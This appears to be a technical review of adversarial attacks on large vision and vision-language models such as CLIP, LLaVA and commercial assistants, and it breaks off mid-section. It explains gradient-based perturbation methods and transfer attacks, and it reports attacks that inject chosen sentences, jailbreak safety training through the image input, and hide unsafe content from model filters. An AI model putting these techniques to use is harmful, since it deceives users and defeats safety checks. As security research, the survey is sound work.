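# Adversarial vulnerability of large pretrained vision and vision-language models

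## How large pretrained vision models work and how they are attacked

Until about 2021, most image-recognition systems learned one task from one labelled collection. A network trained to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart could name only those 1,000. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data, which other people can reuse for many tasks with little or no retraining. The best-known example in vision is CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI released together in 2021. Many multimodal assistants, which answer questions about pictures, now use the image encoder from CLIP or a similar model.

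Like earlier networks, these models can detect things that are not there when someone changes an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency (2025), traces work on evading classifiers back to 1988. It credits two groups, working independently in 2013, with the approach that still dominates, which uses the model's own gradients to find the change that most increases its error. The consequences are most serious where software identifies military targets in drone or satellite images.

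### Contrastive pretraining and the zero-shot rule

An encoder turns an image or a sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict each caption word for word, but this was slow. Matching whole captions to images was easier and made training about four times more efficient in their comparison.

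The matching works on batches. Take N images with their N captions (CLIP used 32,768 at a time) and compute the cosine similarity of every image to every caption. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Of the N² scores, N belong to real pairs. Training raises those and lowers the rest, hence the name "contrastive". Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, write the quantity that training minimises as

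$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The first fraction is the probability that the scores give to image i's own caption among all N captions, and the second is the same thing with images and captions swapped. The temperature τ sets how sharply a difference in cosine becomes a difference in probability. CLIP learns it during training, but Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, because training became unstable above that.

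Classification then needs no further training. The user writes a description for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a tank", and the text encoder embeds them all. This zero-shot classifier chooses the description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. The best CLIP model correctly labelled 76.2% of the test images this way on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. That matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, none of which CLIP had used for training.

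Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.25 with "tank" and 0.22 with "ambulance". Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 25 and 22. A softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, turns them into probabilities:

$$P(\text{tank}) = \frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{22}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

If a perturbation moves the cosines to 0.23 for the tank description and 0.26 for the ambulance description, the gap is again 0.03 but now favors the ambulance, and the output changes from about 95% tank to about 95% ambulance. The angles between the image's embedding and the two descriptions change only slightly, from 75.5 to 76.7 degrees for the tank and from 77.3 to 74.9 degrees for the ambulance. The percentages compare the descriptions on the list with one another and don't measure how sure anyone should be that a tank is present. Adding a third description would change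 them even if the image stayed the same.

### From encoder to assistant

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, adds a projection layer and a language model to the image encoder. Many open models copy the design of LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). In LLaVA, CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the picture. The projection layer, a single matrix, converts each vector to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors along with the user's question as though they were more text. Liu and colleagues first trained the projection layer alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They froze the encoder's weights throughout,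 so training did not change them. Later versions replace the single matrix with a small network, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents the frozen encoder, shallow projector and strong language model as the basic template.

In this design, the language model receives all its information about the image through the encoder, so an attacker can ignore the rest of the model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), working at the French defence company Thales, computed perturbations using only the encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open VLMs they attacked. In the tank example from the previous paragraphs, which comes from their paper, IBM's Granite-Vision model described a picture of a military tank as an ambulance after a change that people could not see.

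Many VLMs also start from the same few encoders. Developers reuse them because training one takes a lot of compute (the largest Vision Transformer in the CLIP paper took 12 days on 256 GPUs), the weights are free to download, and contrastive training has already aligned the embeddings with language. Most of the models in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), including the LLaVA series and Molmo, use the same OpenAI encoder. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) finds that CLIP-type encoders are the most common choice overall, though many later models have moved to SigLIP, a similar encoder whose loss function takes less compute. Models of very different sizes can also share an encoder. Zini and colleagues point out that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has the same vision encoder as the 3-billion one.

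Vision-language models do not all encode images in the same way. *Scope* (2025) lists model families, including Ovis, that take their visual encodings from the language model's own embedding space. Two encoders can also give weight to different regions of the same image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) identifies this as one reason a perturbation made for one encoder may have little effect on a model that uses another.

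### Threat models

Whether a model can be fooled depends on who is attacking it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a specification of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. At the same perturbation size, Zini and colleagues disrupted the Phi-3.5-Vision model's description of an image 93% of the time but steered it to a randomly chosen target only 2% of the time. Both kinds of attack matter for a targeting system, since hiding a tank takes only an untargeted attack, while drawing fire onto an ambulance takes a targeted one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or objectives.

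An attacker's capability usually means a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. Digital images store each colour channel of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each number to change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Such budgets are easy to state and test, but they are artificial, since a real attacker who can paint an object has no reason to stay within them. Carlini and colleagues concede that the per-pixel budget matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under such a small change will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one. A model that withstands every change within the budget may still fail under a realistic attack.

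Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. A query attacker can only submit images and see the resulting scores, or just the final label. According to NIST, recent query attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they have full access to, then tries it on the target. These categories can overlap when models share encoders. An attacker who has never used a particular assistant may still have white-box access to its image encoder if the developer downloaded that encoder from a public site.

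Any of these attacks can be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a defence without adaptive attacks has "very limited utility", because a defence can make the usual attack software fail even though harmful perturbations still exist. They also rule out secrecy as a defence, except for small secrets that the defender can replace easily and that nobody can extract by querying, like a cryptographic key. An encoder that took weeks of computing to train would be hard to replace, so it fits this exception poorly.

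### Computing a perturbation, and training against one

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Calculus gives the gradient of L with respect to the image, which records for every pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every value one small step α in the harmful direction, pulls any value that has strayed beyond the budget back to its limit, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

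$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here x is the original image, $x^t$ is the version after t steps, y is the correct label and θ is the model's weights. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations the budget permits, and Π brings the image back within that budget after each step. Tiny changes to each pixel value are enough because a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and small changes that all push the model's output in the same direction add up.

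Only the loss changes from one kind of target to another. Against CLIP as a classifier, it can be the negated score of the correct description. Zini and colleagues, attacking VLMs, used the distance between the perturbed picture's embedding and that of a photograph of what they wanted the model to describe, and reduced it step by step. Because the search might stop at a poor solution, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that attacks relying only on gradients would rarely do much better. Their supporting experiments used small images, and the conjecture doesn't cover attackers who use other information.

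The same paper gave defence its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the average loss on these perturbed images low. Adversarial training alternates the two by attacking the current model, training it on the attacked images with their correct labels, and then attacking the updated model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks in the paper and over 64% against transfer attacks. According to NIST, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images and requires a lot of computation to generate the attacks. Developers of CLIP-type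 models mostly apply it after pretraining, as adversarial fine-tuning.

### Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

Much of the disagreement about whether foundation models are "robust" comes from using one word for two properties. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set them side by side for a classifier f:

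$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]}_{\text{corruption}} \qquad \underbrace{\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)}_{\text{adversarial}}$$

The first is an average over corruptions c, such as fog, blur or sensor noise, weighted roughly by how often they occur. The second is the worst case within a budget b, and in practice the attacker chooses a new δ for every image. A model can do very well on average and still do very badly in the worst case. Random testing can miss failures that an adversary, who doesn't sample at random, could find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure.

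CLIP's reputation for robustness rests on tests with unfamiliar images. Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven datasets of photographs, sketches and video frames on which ordinary ImageNet networks lose much of their accuracy. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets by up to 75%. That is a large gain, but nobody had used CLIP's weights to choose the images, so the tests did not measure how well it resists attacks designed against it.

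A model can also improve on one of the two properties while getting worse on the other. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP models that others had adversarially fine-tuned. These models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an older network consistently got wrong, which was below ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier found the converse, that a defence attackers had already defeated still made a network noticeably more robust to everyday distortions. A score for one property is therefore weak evidence about the other.

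Whether an image distortion counts as an attack depends on who chooses it, and an attacker's distortion may look the same as ordinary damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open VLMs on 133 kinds and strengths of image damage, with no attacker involved. On the more visual of its two tests, most mild damage lowered accuracy by a point or less, but a few operations, such as crude resampling, lowered it by up to 34 points. An attacker who knows which operations do the most harm can use them without computing gradients. NIST describes real attackers who evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking and blurring images.

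### The question and the evidence

Foundation models may make an adaptive adversary's task harder in some ways and easier in others, compared with task-specific detectors. A detector that a contractor has trained on its own labelled photographs of vehicles has fixed classes, and outsiders may never obtain its weights. A foundation model may rely less on the quirks of one collection, and its operator can reword the text descriptions after the adversary has prepared, so a perturbation tuned to one wording may fail against the next. But its encoder may be publicly available, in which case the adversary can study it at length and might find a single perturbation that works against every system that uses it.

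Six kinds of evidence help show how vulnerable these models are. Attack experiments can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. Comparisons across models show whether size or training method matters, provided the attack stays the same. Tests of defences are only as informative as the adaptive attacks they include. Mathematical guarantees cover every perturbation within a stated distance, but none beyond it. Physical trials include the effects of printing, distance, light and the camera. Observations from war involve adversaries with strong reasons to adapt, but they usually come without access to the model or a reliable count of how often the deception failed.

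## Attack experiments with full access to the model

White-box experiments, which give the attacker full access to the model, come closest to measuring its worst case, though an attack may fail only because it is weak. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model that truly resists white-box attackers also resists attackers with less access, but a model can resist those attackers and still be vulnerable to white-box ones.

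These experiments don't measure how well an attacker without access to the model's weights would do. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) attacked ten models without using their weights. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, they steered between 25% and 68% of the descriptions, depending on the model. Some white-box attacks succeed close to 100% of the time with a limit of 4/255.

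### CLIP's labels

Adversarial examples for CLIP appeared about a week after OpenAI announced the model, in the blog post *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. Existing gradient methods apply directly, because CLIP's image encoder is a classifier like any other once the user has fixed the list of descriptions (*Robust CLIP*, 2024).

The blog post also reported that a perturbation aimed at one description carried over surprisingly well to related descriptions. Rewording the labels is therefore less likely to defeat a prepared perturbation, at least if the new wording means much the same as the old.

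*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) used ImageNet and 15 other image datasets to show that changes too small to see can significantly reduce CLIP's accuracy on tasks it was not trained for. The paper's proposed defense, a form of adversarial fine-tuning called TeCoA, raised accuracy under attack by more than 31 percentage points on average. Across 14 datasets, CLIP without this defense labels about 62% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy falls to about 0.05%, worse than random guessing, when an attacker may change each pixel value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

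Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, called CLIP a "single point of failure" for assistants such as LLaVA that use it to process images, because an attack that breaks CLIP should fool those assistants too.

### Captions and conversations

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, had a particular victim in mind: an honest user who asks about a picture that somebody else has altered. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters that joins a CLIP encoder to a language model. Since it writes sentences instead of choosing from a list, the attack needs a different loss. Schlarmann and Hein used the probability of the correct caption, word by word:

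$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x+\delta)$$

Each term is the probability that the model gives to the next word of a correct caption y, given the image and the words before it. Increasing the sum makes the correct caption less likely. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the sentence they want and minimises the sum.

CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. Zero is the worst score, and good systems exceed 100. On 1,000 photographs from COCO, OpenFlamingo's score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions shuffled among the wrong photographs scored about 3. After one of these attacks, the model captioned a plane taking off as "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl". Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that require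 general knowledge, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at a budget of 1/255.

A targeted attack counted as a success only if the output contained the attacker's exact sentence. "Please reset your password" appeared for 52% of the images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. A longer false sentence about the side effects of vaccination appeared for 4% and 84%, respectively. These runs used 500 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, because more steps would have taken too much compute on the full test. Schlarmann and Hein also varied the number of steps at 1/255 on a smaller set of 100 images. Targeted success was zero after 10 steps, so a test that short could have suggested that the model was immune to targeted attacks, but it rose to 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000.

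Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether safety training still works when a model is attacked through its image input. They used four open VLMs (LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4). They altered the image to make the first words of a chosen abusive reply as likely as possible, since a model that starts such a reply tends to continue it. The attack succeeded every time on all four models, within 500 steps.

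In the same team's tests with text alone, by contrast, existing methods for finding harmful prompts succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the methods were weak, the team built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, each with a working prompt that brute-force search had already found. The better of the two methods missed the solution in almost 90% of these cases, so its failures were poor evidence of robustness. Pixel values are much easier to search than words because an attacker can follow the gradient by changing pixels slightly, and words don't allow such small changes.

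The attacks behind the 100% figure started from random noise, with no fixed limit on the change, so they don't show that the same attack can be hidden in an ordinary photograph. Carlini and colleagues also describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average distortions in their results differ by a factor of only three to four and a half.

### Attacking only the encoder

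Both of these teams computed gradients through the whole model, including the language model. Zini and colleagues tested the single-point-of-failure idea more directly with their encoder-only attack. For the targeted version, they randomly paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with another and tried to make the first photograph's embedding match the second's. For the untargeted version, they pushed each photograph's embedding as far as they could from its original position. Each attack ran for 50 steps. The VLM then described the altered photograph in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the description matched the target or, for untargeted attacks, differed from the original description.

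| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

FastVLM is the most telling case because its encoder holds only 1.6% of the parameters, yet disturbing it was enough to change nearly every description. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, the attack took about 100 seconds per image for the Qwen model, whereas an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. That failure reflects a particular implementation, since Schlarmann and Hein had succeeded through a full model three years earlier.

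Zini and colleagues wrote their budgets as fractions of the whole pixel range, so the budgets are larger than they look. A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, roughly 13 times the smallest that Schlarmann and Hein used. Granite-Vision made its mistake about the tank at this budget. At 0.20, or 51/255, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fifth of the range, which is often enough to leave visible traces.

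The untargeted figures also depend on the judge. Zini and colleagues don't report how often it labeled two descriptions of an unattacked image as different, so some of the successes may be its mistakes. Even so, the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks is wide for all four models. Random pairing accounts for some of the gap, because it often matched subjects that are less alike than a tank and an ambulance, such as a dog in a meadow and a bedside lamp.

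### Weak attacks and strong ones

Two recent tests of LLaVA-1.5 gave very different results. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the 13-billion-parameter version on 500 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked the 7-billion-parameter version, which has the same kind of CLIP encoder, and reduced its accuracy from 75.5% to zero on the same question set at the same budget.

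The size of the language model is an unlikely explanation, because the attacks differed so much. Fox and colleagues used between 5 and 30 steps. Malik and colleagues first ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD against a single correct answer, which left accuracy at 26.3%. They then attacked with several acceptable answers and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. These later attacks removed the remaining 26 points without increasing the budget. Scoring also contributed, because Fox and colleagues accepted an answer if it contained a correct answer or formed part of one, which makes errors harder to cause.

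Fox and colleagues' results suggest that their attack was weak. They also tried a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the photograph with any other image, and LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. A model can guess many yes-or-no answers without a useful image, but an attacker with this budget can choose an image that favours the wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidance treats the failure of an unlimited attack as a sign of incorrect application.

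The same doubt applies to their result for Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta's open model, which they judged relatively more robust than LLaVA because it lost at most 10.4 points. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 42.8%, against the 75.2% that Meta reports, a difference they attribute mainly to their own set-up. Its accuracy under attack also rose from 33.0% to 36.2% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Fox and colleagues mention a less reassuring result from Meta on the safety filter it built to accompany this model. At 8/255, PGD raised the share of harmful content that the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%.

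Zini and colleagues could steer Phi-3.5-Vision only 2% of the time, and they call it highly robust. The main evidence for this is that the same 50-step attack worked on more than 40% of the images for Granite-Vision, so something about Phi-3.5-Vision hindered the attack.

But the attack may be flawed. Phi-3.5's targeted success rate fell from 2.0% to 1.6% when the budget quadrupled. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, advises that an attack is probably flawed if its success falls as its budget grows. This fall is small and could be chance, but even an unchanged rate would be odd. A rate this low might also come entirely from the judge, if it wrongly accepts one or two unrelated pairs in a hundred. Fifty steps is also few for a targeted attack, going by Schlarmann and Hein's figures, although they attacked a different model and demanded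 an exact sentence. With 10,000 steps, Malik and colleagues' targeted success on ordinary LLaVA approached 100%, in a small test of 25 photographs with three target captions each.

The untargeted result is the strongest evidence against the robustness of Phi-3.5's encoder, since small changes disrupted 93% of the model's descriptions. One possible explanation for the weak targeted result is that the attack matched the wrong internal features. Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to whichever features each model made accessible, and Phi-3.5's language model may rely on different ones. In that case, the attack could match the target's features without producing the target description, while a large disturbance would still ruin the output. Their pseudocode adds another uncertainty because it moves pixels in proportion to the gradient, whereas the method they name uses only the gradient's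 sign. Proportional steps could be very short on some encoders.

A weak or mismatched attack seems the more likely explanation. A test with a known solution, like those Carlini, Nasr and colleagues planted for text, could check this directly. At a budget of 255/255, the target photograph itself is always a perfect solution. If the attack can't produce the target description even at that budget, its 2% result isn't evidence about Phi-3.5. If it can, the next test would be to run the attack for thousands of steps through the full model at a small budget.

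### Why broad pretraining leaves the weakness in place

The oldest explanation that still has wide support combines the size of the input with a nearly linear response. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it in 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the score for "tank" were simply a weighted sum of the n pixel values, with weights $w_i$. An attacker who may change each value by ε lowers it wherever the weight is positive and raises it wherever the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score down:

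$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = -\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = -\varepsilon m n \qquad\qquad |\Delta_{\text{noise}}| \sim \varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$$

The second equality assumes for simplicity that all the weights have the same size m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of n. With the 338,688 values of a 336-by-336 image, the attack moves the score about 580 times as far as the noise does, and pretraining on more images doesn't reduce the number of values. This gap would explain how a model can cope with grain and blur and still be fooled by a change of 1/255.

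The linear part of this account can't be quite right for current models. If the model's response were linear throughout the perturbation budget, a single full-sized step would find roughly the best perturbation. In Schlarmann and Hein's test at 1/255, one step left the caption score at 73.9, and 5,000 steps brought it down to 7.5. The response must therefore be quite nonlinear even within that small range. The attacker needs only a gradient that points roughly the right way at each step, which is a much weaker requirement than linearity.

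High input dimension makes the attack possible, but training has a large effect on how much damage it does. Malik and colleagues built a version of LLaVA around an encoder that had the same architecture and size as CLIP's but had been trained on attacked images from the start. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, this version kept an average caption score of 41.6, against 1.1 for the version with ordinary CLIP.

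Malik and colleagues argue that attacks work by pushing an image just outside the region of embedding space that real photographs occupy. In their account, pretraining teaches the encoder to handle that region, and its behaviour just outside is unstable. They tested this by adding random noise to clean and attacked images. The embeddings of the attacked images moved much further, and they moved back towards the originals, with cosine similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.71. This is decent evidence about the attacks they ran, but they also say that noise doesn't protect against an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to it. If such an attacker can find perturbations that survive the noise, then instability is common in adversarial images but doesn't explain why they exist.

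The third explanation is that the perturbations carry real information that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues argued for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered images until a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, relabelled each image with the mistaken class, and trained a new network only on these images. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered test images far better than chance. It could only have learned to do this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of cats.

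This account fits contrastive pretraining well. The loss rewards any pattern that helps match a picture with its caption, whether or not a person would recognise it, and more data from the same kinds of source will reinforce the patterns that remain predictive. The blog post's observation that CLIP perturbations carry over to related descriptions also fits, though it would follow anyway if related descriptions have similar embeddings. However, Ilyas and colleagues studied image classifiers, not CLIP.

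Malik and colleagues' figures suggest that training an encoder on attacks only slightly reduces its performance on some tasks with ordinary images. LLaVA scored 120.3 on unaltered COCO photographs with the attack-trained encoder, against 121.3 with ordinary CLIP. Accuracy fell further on questions that require reading text in a picture, from 42.9% to 39.0%. If fragile patterns supplied much of CLIP's accuracy, an encoder that had learned to ignore them should perform much worse. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two encoders didn't necessarily learn from the same pictures. Still, it suggests that ordinary pretraining picks up fragile patterns because its loss doesn't penalize them, even where more robust patterns would work almost as well.

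## Transfer attacks on commercial multimodal assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their assistants, so outsiders usually turn to transfer attacks, often without querying the assistant first. The simplest transfer attacks work poorly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many transfer attacks on ordinary image classifiers under the same conditions. A basic iterative attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images but a Vision Transformer on only 7.5%, even though any wrong label counted as a success and the perturbation budget was 16/255. A single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but the transformer on 11.9%. The iterative attack had apparently overfitted to quirks of ResNet-50 that the transformer didn't share.

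Attacks on assistants now do much better than this at the harder task of making the model describe a particular scene that isn't in the image.

### Matching a target on public encoders

The attacker chooses a photograph of whatever the assistant should report, such as an ambulance, and a set of public image encoders, usually from the CLIP family. The altered picture's embedding should come close to the ambulance photograph's embedding on all of these encoders at once. In the notation of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, slightly adapted, the attacker looks for

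$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\,f_j(x_t)\big)$$

where x is the original image, $x_t$ is the target photograph and $f_j$ is the j-th of T surrogate encoders. With a single encoder taken from the victim itself, this is nearly the same as the encoder-only attack of Zini and colleagues.

Averaging over several encoders helps for the same reason that more training examples help a model generalise. A perturbation that works on only one encoder may depend on that encoder's quirks, while one that works on many probably uses something they share. Liu and colleagues prove that if the surrogates are random draws from a population of models, the perturbation's average loss over the population approaches the best achievable value, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They concede that real surrogates aren't independent draws, so the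 theorem motivates their experiments but doesn't guarantee the results.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP encoders and two open assistants, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and measured whether the layers of different models placed the photographs in similar positions relative to one another. The late layers matched to a considerable degree, and some pairs of layers before the last matched better than the last layers did, so an attack that uses only the final embedding ignores useful information. LLaVA's similarity to CLIP is unsurprising because its image encoder is a CLIP model. Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make the same comparison for GPT or Claude.

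An attack can also overfit to its target image. One photograph of an ambulance shows one vehicle from one angle, and the surrogates may respond to details that have little to do with ambulances. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) addresses this by generating a set of pictures from a text description and aiming at a weighted mixture of the best ones.

The perturbations also seem to contain a faint picture of the target. Liu and colleagues found that they looked more like the target object as the number of surrogates grew, and when Nie and colleagues amplified theirs, outlines of the target scene appeared. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real features. An assistant may therefore describe both the original image and the target. Given a photograph of a toy fire engine altered to resemble geese, Gemini 3.1 reported "a duck superimposed over a colorful,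 toy-like structure". That description would give a person good reason to be suspicious, but software that only searched it for "duck" would miss the warning.

### From Bard to O-Attack

In 2023 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues published images they had altered to mislead Bard, Google's assistant at the time. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same images misled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time.

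Several methods followed in 2025. AnyAttack trained a network to generate perturbations. M-Attack matched random crops of the image, FOA-Attack added a patch-by-patch comparison, and X-Transfer improved the choice of surrogates and image transformations. MPCAttack (2026) combined CLIP with encoders trained in other ways.

Nie and colleagues designed O-Attack to reduce overfitting further. It matches several late layers, randomly switches off parts of the surrogates while it searches, and uses captions as well as pictures, pulling the image towards descriptions of the target and away from descriptions of the original. It also rewards agreement among surrogates. The quantity that the attack tries to increase is

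$$\hat\mu_v-\lambda_v\hat\sigma_v^2+\alpha\,\big(\hat\mu_t-\lambda_t\hat\sigma_t^2\big)$$

where $\hat\mu_v$ is the average similarity to the target picture across surrogates and crops, and $\hat\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of those similarities. The terms with subscript t do the same for the captions, and α and the two λs are weights. Suppose one perturbation has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 on two surrogates, and another has 0.6 on both. The averages are equal, but the first has a variance of 0.09 and the second has none, so O-Attack prefers the second. That makes sense if the aim is to fool a third model that nobody can inspect.

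The main test used 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen targets, a budget of 16/255 and the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack. An attempt succeeded if a language model rated the assistant's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture as similar enough. On ten commercial models, O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 64.6% for MPCAttack, 44.0% for FOA-Attack, 36.2% for M-Attack and 2.1% for AnyAttack. O-Attack's rates ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok. Each image took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card.

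On six of these models, Nie and colleagues also tried smaller budgets:

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| Average, O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
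| Average, M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |

The paper calls all ten models "frontier", but at least two of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a fast version of Grok, were smaller or cheaper than their makers' best models at the time. At least four of the ten, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, also have public weights, although the attack didn't use them.

The perturbations didn't depend on how the user worded the request. On questions about pictures, they lowered the six models' average soft accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. Soft accuracy gives partial credit for answers that only some human annotators gave. M-Attack had steered the descriptions only about 40% of the time, but it lowered soft accuracy to 29.3%, so an attack that misses its target can still stop a model from recognising what is in the picture.

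This matters most when the attacker wants to hide something. Nie and colleagues asked two later models whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence or illegal activity. GPT-5.5 detected it in 76.3% of the unaltered pictures and 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 65.7% and 1.0%.

### What more surrogates add

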